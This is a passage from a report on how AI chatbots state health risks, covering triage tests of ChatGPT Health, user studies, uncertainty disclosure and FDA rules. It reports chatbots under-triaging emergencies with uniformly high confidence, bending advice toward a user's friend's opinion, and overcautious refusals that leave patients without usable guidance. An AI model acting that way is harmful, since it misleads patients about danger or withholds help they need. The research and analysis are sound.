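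Users also missed useful information in the models' replies. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of users' final answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were right. Users' own lists were hardly better, at 38.7%, so users weren't good at picking out the right suggestions. One participant gave as a reason that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

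All three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical tests but doubt that this will necessarily help users. In their experiment, models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using them answered correctly. Simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their scores for each scenario were only weakly related to the participants' scores.

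The 43.0% figure reflects what people chose from a list when given an imaginary case. Someone frightened by real symptoms might describe them more fully or be more eager to believe good news.

### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team mostly from Mount Sinai in New York began testing its advice on how urgently patients needed care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 medical cases, each with and without details such as test results. They gave ChatGPT Health 16 versions of each of these 60 descriptions and collected 960 responses. The versions differed in the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the patient repeated someone else's opinion.

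ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department. Half of the case descriptions had a single right answer. Among these, it was right in 93.0% of the cases that needed a doctor within weeks and 76.9% of those that needed one within 24 to 48 hours, but in only 48.4% of emergencies and 35.2% of cases where the person could stay home.

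ChatGPT Health advised less urgent care than the condition required (*under-triage*) in 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%). Each time, it told the patient to see a doctor within one or two days.

The alarming 52% under-triage rate comes from only two medical situations, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, which is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 responses and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. An extra test covering stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery produced no under-triage in 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 would lower the rate to 17%. Neither rate shows how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because both depend on which cases the researchers chose.

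The asthma errors are still worrying because of how the chatbot reached them. In one response, it had the information it needed and called the patient's raised carbon dioxide "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but still advised waiting, arguing that the findings didn't prove immediate respiratory failure. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the system recognises classic emergencies but performs poorly when the danger lies in how a condition is likely to develop.

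Other people's opinions affected the advice when two levels of care were both reasonable. The recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses (13.3%) with an added remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", compared with 8 of 240 (3.3%) without one.

The paper's summary attributes these shifts to friends or relatives who played symptoms down, but according to its methods section, some of the remarks were false alarms. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 shifts that occurred with a remark stayed within the range the doctors considered acceptable. The remarks had no significant effect in clear cases, including the emergencies. The test therefore shows that a friend's opinion can change ChatGPT Health's advice in a borderline case, but not that it can stop ChatGPT Health from recognising an obvious emergency.

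ChatGPT Health's crisis-line banner was also unreliable. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description contained only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. Those results didn't make the patient any safer, but someone who usually sees such warnings could take a missing one as reassurance.

In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots rated their confidence in each recommendation. Of 1,665 ratings, 95.6% were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged, so the ratings would not have warned users about any of these errors.

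### What OpenAI and other critics replied

OpenAI objected to how the researchers had used ChatGPT Health. A spokesperson, Brianna Bower, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company said the product is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions and add context. It also said that only a limited number of people had access and that it was still working on safety before a wider release. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* reports OpenAI's argument that the Oxford experiment used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company has since corrected some of the problems.

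*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) criticizes the test in more detail. The prompt required a single letter from A to D and a numerical confidence score. It also told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose an option even if it would normally ask a question first. ChatGPT Health would have had to reduce a reply such as "see a doctor tomorrow, but go to the emergency department tonight if your breathing gets worse" to a single letter. The paper cites evidence that language models behave differently when they pick from a list than when they write freely.

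This is a reasonable objection to treating the 52% as a rate for ordinary conversations. Ramaswamy and colleagues accept that their format couldn't capture conditional advice, but argue that real users would probably get worse results because people leave out symptoms and misapply advice.

The Oxford experiment partly supports both sides. Its conversations were open-ended, and some people added missing details when a model asked. Many never did, and the results were still poor. Follow-up questions also might not have helped in the asthma response, where the chatbot already had the patient's carbon dioxide level. In a fair retest, real people would discuss the same emergencies freely with the current product, and researchers would record what those people decided to do.

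### From advice to injury

To show that a stated risk harmed someone, an investigator would need to know what the chatbot wrote, what the person did because of it, and what would have happened otherwise. A saved conversation can establish what the chatbot wrote. The other two are harder to establish, since a patient who read "under 1%", stayed home and died of a bleed might have stayed home anyway, or might have died even if she had sought care.

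Healthcare Brew mentions a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". This allegation is not a court's finding, and it doesn't concern a stated probability, so it isn't evidence of how people respond to risk figures.

The experiments also did not measure whether a person in real danger took a precaution after an AI system stated a probability. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a chatbot without users. Bean and colleagues included users, but those users made choices for imaginary patients. LeClerc's students acted on stated probabilities and could gain or lose a little money, but the probabilities came from a weather forecast and the road at risk was virtual.

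### False reassurance and its opposite

*False reassurance* is an answer that leads someone to skip a precaution the true risk warranted. Advice that treats an asthma attack as less urgent than it is (under-triage) becomes false reassurance if the patient believes it and waits. Over-triage sends people to appointments they don't need.

In the ChatGPT Health test, 64.8% of responses for people who could safely stay home recommended getting care. Most of these recommended a scheduled appointment, and none recommended the emergency department. The share recommending care was 95.3% when the description contained only symptoms and 34.4% when it also included details such as test results. People at home seldom have test results, so someone with an ordinary sore throat may nearly always be advised to see a doctor.

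Each needless appointment does far less harm than a missed emergency, but there can be many more of them. Suppose 1,000 people ask about their symptoms, and 10 have an emergency while the rest could stay home. At the test's error rates, the chatbot would miss about 5 emergencies and recommend about 640 needless appointments. If a missed emergency does 200 times as much harm as a needless appointment, the missed emergencies would do about 1.6 times as much harm in total as the appointments. If it does 10,000 times as much, the appointments would hardly matter. These totals are only an illustration, since the error rates come from a few invented cases and not everyone would follow the advice.

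Over-triage also does more harm if it teaches people to ignore advice. In the earlier example of 1,000 headache patients, a hospital trip counts as 1 and a missed bleed as 200, so sending everyone to hospital gives a total of 1,000 if they all go. If 40% stay home, as happened before Hurricane Ike, and four of the 10 people with a bleed are among them, the total rises to 1,400, with 600 from the trips and 800 from the missed bleeds. A developer who tries to eliminate false reassurance by sending everyone to hospital could therefore still end up with missed emergencies, even though the advice itself misses none.

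Bean and colleagues warn that developers may have a reason to make chatbots overcautious, which could overwhelm health services. But in their own experiment, people who used a chatbot didn't judge the scenarios to be significantly more urgent than the control group did, and both groups tended to choose too little care.

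## Disclosing uncertainty and stating a risk well

To prevent false reassurance without alarming everyone, developers can warn people that the system makes mistakes, and they can word each risk so that people know how uncertain the estimate is and what to do about the risk. Researchers have tested both methods mostly by measuring trust, so there is less evidence about how they affect what people do.

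### What a warning changes

Zhou and colleagues compared the usual notice, "AI can make mistakes", with a much fuller warning. They showed 500 US adults five prewritten health conversations with a chatbot. A control group of 116 saw only the notice, below the conversations. The other 384 first read cards that each described one risk of language models, gave an example of a health conversation that had gone wrong, and explained the problem. Some read about general risks and others about risks specific to health. About half also read cards on how language models work.

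Participants then rated 11 statements, including one about whether they would feel comfortable acting on a chatbot's information. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.13 with the notice and 2.73 with the cards, a difference of just under half a standard deviation. The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones, although the general cards also used health examples. The cards on how the models work had no clear additional effect.

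The cards didn't make people feel surer about when to use a chatbot. Their confidence in that decision averaged 3.97 with the notice and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could be due to chance. In written comments, many people concluded that they should check important information but rarely said what they would check or how. One wanted every such answer to "just produce a warning that says 'CONSULT A REAL DOCTOR'".

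Zhou and colleagues connect this with older research showing that frightening health messages work better when they also explain how to respond. Someone who accepts a warning about smoking knows to quit, but a person with a headache who accepts that chatbots make mistakes still doesn't know whether to go to hospital.

The cards had the largest effect on people who knew little about AI. In the control group, people who did worst on a two-question test about language models trusted chatbots most. Among people who scored this low, the cards brought trust closer to that of better-informed participants. This helps if their trust was too high to begin with, which is likely. But the cards were full of bad answers, so they could also have made people more likely to reject good ones. The experiment didn't test this, because nobody had to accept or reject advice.

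Because the control group saw the usual notice, the experiment can't show whether that notice has any effect. A test in Germany suggests that general notices do little. In October 2023, researchers showed 508 adults a chatbot conversation about nanoparticles in sunscreen, after warning half of them that the chatbot's data came from unknown sources and might be poor. The warning didn't significantly change how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. More than half of the participants failed a memory check about the warning, but excluding them didn't change the result. The conversation was accurate and the subject fairly harmless, so people had little reason to be suspicious.

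A reminder may work better when people have to use the answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 Americans two difficult logic questions from the US law school admission test and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to count by eye. Each person answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that good and bad advice were about equally common. One group saw the advice as it was. The others saw it with one of three changes:

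- a reminder to verify it, because the chatbot might not know the full context
- red highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability
- the final answer left out, so that people had to work it out from the explanation

Bo and colleagues then looked at the cases where a person's first answer had differed from the advice, and calculated:

appropriate reliance = share of good advice followed ÷ share of bad advice followed

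If someone follows 60% of the good advice and 40% of the bad, the ratio of the two rates is 1.5. If a warning halves both rates, to 30% and 20%, the ratio is still 1.5. It rises only if she gets better at telling good advice from bad.

On the logic questions, the reminder raised this ratio significantly. The other two changes helped people resist bad advice but didn't significantly improve the ratio. On the jars, none of the three improved it, and people took much longer when the answer was left out. The reminder's one success in six comparisons could be luck. Bo and colleagues also suspect that people would stop noticing a reminder that appears under every answer.

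### Ranges and trust

A developer can show how uncertain a particular figure is instead of warning about chatbots in general. One worry is that people will lose trust in a source that admits doubt. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), using statistics on subjects such as unemployment, migration and the number of tigers in India. According to AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*, their five studies included 5,780 people in the UK. Some saw only the figure, some saw it with a numerical range, and some with a sentence explaining that it was uncertain.

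The range slightly lowered trust in the figure and had no significant effect on trust in its source. The sentence lowered trust in the figure more, and slightly lowered trust in the source. In the last study, BBC News ran three versions of an article about new employment statistics. Trust did not differ significantly between versions among the 1,700 readers who answered a survey.

A follow-up, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, also found that trust in the figure fell more when uncertainty was given as a general statement than as a range. Trust in the source fell in only one of its two studies. The paper advises communicators against replacing a known range with a statement like "there is some uncertainty around this figure".

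In the first set of studies, people didn't notice any uncertainty when the only sign of it was a word such as "about" or "estimated". A headache patient who reads "about 5%" will therefore probably take it as exactly 5%, so a chatbot has to write something like "2% to 10%" to show her that the figure is uncertain.

These results come from official statistics with measured uncertainty, but a chatbot can write "2% to 10%" as easily as "5%" without a source for either. Even a range with a good source can mislead. The studies of the Ottawa rule found a bleed in 1.6% to 10% of patients with a sudden, severe headache. That range describes how the average varied between groups of patients, not the limits of one person's risk, which could be higher than 10% if several warning signs are present.

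### Guidance on what to check

A range suits a single number, but a long answer about a headache also makes many claims in words. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built U-Lens, a system that picks out doubtful phrases in a long answer and ranks them. It describes what might be wrong with each phrase and suggests how to check it. Eighteen young adults who regularly used AI each checked two AI-written texts about a person, an event or a scientific topic. They used U-Lens for one text and, for the other, labels that rated the support for each sentence as low, medium or high. They could check only five items per text.

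With U-Lens, people finished in 22.3 minutes on average instead of 28.8. They wasted an average of 0.13 checks on statements that had no error, versus 1.75 with the labels. They also judged more of the checked items correctly, 72.5% versus 62.5%, though with so few people that difference could be due to chance.

However, six of the 18 worried that the markings broke up their reading, and one admitted to paying little attention to the unmarked parts. Such a reader might miss a wrong dose that the system failed to mark. The texts weren't about health, and Mei and colleagues had screened out nearly flawless ones, so the study shows only that specific guidance saves effort when there are errors to find. Still, U-Lens showed people what to check and how, which Zhou and colleagues' participants could rarely work out for themselves.

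### Four ways to answer a question about danger

A chatbot answering the headache patient could state the risk as a number with its range and source, describe it only in words, recommend the safe action without mentioning the risk, or ask for missing facts before estimating it.

A number with a range and a source lets people with different stakes make different decisions from the same answer. The source also lets them, or a nurse they phone, check whether the figure fits their case. The main objection is that the chatbot may not have such a figure. An invented range and source would be worse than an obvious guess because they would look like research. The approach therefore depends on the chatbot disclosing when it has found no figure.

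The best argument for using words alone is that nobody can reliably count the outcomes for every question people might ask a chatbot. Zhou and colleagues point out that the standard advice on communicating risk assumes someone can, so they suggest describing the situations in which harm is likely to arise. For a patient with unusual symptoms, "I don't know how likely this is, but sudden pain makes it more likely" is more honest than giving a figure such as 2.3%.

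Readers often turn verbal descriptions of risk into inaccurate numbers, and a vague statement of doubt reduces trust more than a numerical range does. When good figures exist, as they do for sudden headaches, there is little reason to withhold them.

Stating only the safe action works well in emergencies. A frightened person can follow "go to hospital now" without having to interpret a probability. A percentage might make them less likely to go, as it made the students in LeClerc's study less likely to take precautions that were only just worthwhile.

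But seeing a probability improved the students' decisions overall, while advice alone did not improve them significantly. Advice without a number also hides the risk level at which the developer chose to recommend action, so a patient whose trip turns out to be needless may think the chatbot made a mistake.

Asking for missing facts can improve the estimate more than any choice of wording. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%, depending on how fast the pain came on. The average is 1.05%, which is above the 0.5% threshold, so without asking, the chatbot should send every such patient to hospital, a loss of one trip each. If it asks, the half with the lower risk can stay home, with an average loss equivalent to 0.2 of a trip. Asking therefore reduces the average loss per patient by 0.4 of a trip, from 1 to (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6.

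The calculation also shows when a question is pointless. If the possible risks were 2% and 10%, the patient should go to hospital either way, so asking first would only delay her. People may also fail to answer, as often happened in the Oxford experiment. A chatbot should ask first only if the reply could change the action it recommends and the delay is safe. Otherwise, it can recommend the action immediately and ask afterwards.

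For the headache, these approaches work better together. The patient first needs to know what to do, because waiting is dangerous. She then needs the number, so she can see why the trip is worthwhile even if it turns out to be unnecessary.

### When someone can't easily see a doctor

A chatbot can leave out the number without refusing to help. A chatbot that replies "I can't assess medical risks, please see a doctor" gives the patient no way to tell an urgent headache from an ordinary one. That reply does little harm to someone who can see a doctor today, but the West Health-Gallup survey found that some people who ask chatbots about their health can't pay for a doctor's visit.

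In the earlier example of 1,000 people with headaches, 100 have an 8% risk of a bleed and 900 have a 0.22% risk. Suppose a trip to hospital counts as 4 units of harm for each of them instead of 1, because they would have to borrow money or lose a day's pay. An untreated bleed still counts as 200, so their threshold for going is 2%. Suppose also that fast onset picks out exactly the 100 people at high risk.

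| What the chatbot tells them | Who goes | Cost of trips | Loss from bleeds at home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful, and they stay home | Nobody | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Nothing useful, and they all go | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Their own risk, 8% or 0.22% | 100 | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| "Go if the pain peaked within seconds" | 100 | 400 | 400 | 800 |

In this example, a refusal costs at least two and a half times as much as an accurate estimate. Real people who get a refusal might search elsewhere or ask a relative, so the true difference is probably smaller. Encouragingly, the bottom row shows that the warning sign works as well as the percentages. A chatbot with no reliable figure can still help someone who can't afford a needless trip by telling her which signs make the trip worth the money.

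A fixed instruction works less well for people with different stakes. Someone who considers an untreated bleed 700 times as bad as a trip should make the trip even if the risk of a bleed is only 0.22%, but following the instruction would keep her at home. Giving the number along with the warning sign would help her too.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) is a public set of rules for how the company wants its models to behave. It lists "expressing uncertainty" and "providing users with the information they need to make their own informed decisions" among the ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes. The second seems to support giving a figure when a good one exists, because someone deciding whether a headache justifies a trip to hospital needs to know roughly how likely a bleed is.

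Zvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reproduces the headings of an earlier version of the spec, in which OpenAI told models to state their assumptions, ask clarifying questions when appropriate, and "provide information without giving regulated advice". A chatbot could follow the last instruction by explaining the risk of a bleed in detail but not answering the patient's question about whether to go.

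That version also classed "Express uncertainty" as a guideline. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company designed guidelines so that the context of a conversation can change them, while a user must give an explicit instruction to override a stronger default such as truthfulness. If the classification still applies, a user who obviously wants a short, simple answer could get one without the uncertainty and never know it was missing.

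OpenAI presents the rules as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what its models do, and concedes that "our production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The rules therefore show how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but tests such as the one of ChatGPT Health are better evidence of what people get. OpenAI also names communicating uncertainty well among the skills that will matter more as systems become more autonomous, and notes that a model rarely knows the user's full situation, which is a good reason for it to ask how quickly the pain began.

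### How the US regulator treats a disease probability

In the United States, software that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets a 2016 law that exempts some software that supports medical decisions. According to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, exempt software must, among other criteria, be intended to support or advise a health professional and allow that professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations.

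The FDA's 2022 guidance made it hard for software that outputs a probability to qualify for an exemption. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* quotes a controversial sentence about software that "identifies a risk probability" for a specific patient. National Law Review explains that the FDA considered such software to fail the third criterion, which concerns supporting a professional's decisions. Software that displayed "this patient has a 5% chance of a brain bleed" to a doctor would therefore not have been exempt.

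The FDA deleted that sentence when it revised the guidance on 6 January 2026. It also announced that it would not enforce the device rules against some software that gives a doctor a single recommendation. DLA Piper (2026) describes one of the FDA's examples, a program that summarises a radiologist's findings and adds "a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines" for the professional to review. A program that analyses the scan itself still counts as a device. FDA Law Blog notes that single-recommendation software still fails the third criterion, so the FDA could later decide to enforce the rules against it.

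Lawyers mostly agree on how far the change goes. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says it is not "a fundamental deregulatory shift". The guidance is particularly unclear about urgent decisions, such as those about a possible brain bleed. According to National Law Review, the FDA removed most of the language under which software for time-critical decisions automatically failed the third criterion, but at least one passage still excludes such software.

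The exemption covers software for health professionals, so the revision doesn't by itself exempt a chatbot that gives the same 5% to a patient. The requirement that doctors be able to review the basis for a recommendation would help patients too, because a patient who knows which people a figure describes can notice if her case is different.

### The headache answer, rewritten

The patient in the opening example had a sudden, severe headache and read that the chance of a bleed was "under 1%". A better answer might be:

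> Go to an emergency department now. If you can't get there safely, call an ambulance. A severe headache that comes on suddenly is sometimes caused by bleeding around the brain. In a 2022 review of alert adults who went to hospital with a severe headache that had peaked within an hour, about 5 in 100 had a bleed, and the figure ranged from about 2 to 10 in 100 between studies. It may be lower for people who haven't gone to hospital, and I can't work out your own risk from what you've told me. Tell the staff how long the pain took to reach its worst, whether your neck hurts and whether you passed out. Pain that peaks within seconds is a strong reason to suspect a bleed, but don't stay home just because you lack the other signs. Tell me if the pain built up slowly over many hours, because then these figures don't apply to you. Also tell me if something would stop you from going, such as the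 cost.

The figures are the best-supported part of the answer. They come from Walton and colleagues' review and, as the answer states, apply only to people who had gone to hospital. At a threshold of 0.5%, staying home would be the better choice only if the risk at home were about a tenth of the 5% average or lower.

For a patient whose threshold is 2%, because the trip is a burden of 4 units for her, it is less clear whether she should go. The average of 5% is above her threshold, but the lowest study's estimate of 1.6% is below it. In the last line of its answer, the chatbot invites her to explain this so that it can help her find less burdensome care, instead of leaving her to choose between the emergency department and nothing.

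The warning signs come from the Ottawa rule, which researchers tested on patients in hospital. A frightened person at home may misjudge whether her pain peaked in seconds or minutes, or take a missing sign as proof that she is safe, so the answer presents the signs as things to report to the staff.

The evidence for the way the answer presents the risk is weaker. Reviews of number formats support giving rates with the same denominator, and research on official statistics suggests that giving a range reduces trust only slightly. Adding a probability to advice led LeClerc's students to follow the advice more closely, but their decisions about salting roads were hypothetical. The Oxford conversations show that patients leave out facts a chatbot needs, but they don't show that patients would respond to the questions at the end of the answer.

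No published trial seems to have given people with real symptoms an answer like this one and recorded whether they went to hospital. Such a trial should also test a shorter version, because Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations make people more confident in an answer whether or not it is right. The shorter version could keep the instruction to go to hospital, the "5 in 100" with its range, and the question about how fast the pain came on.
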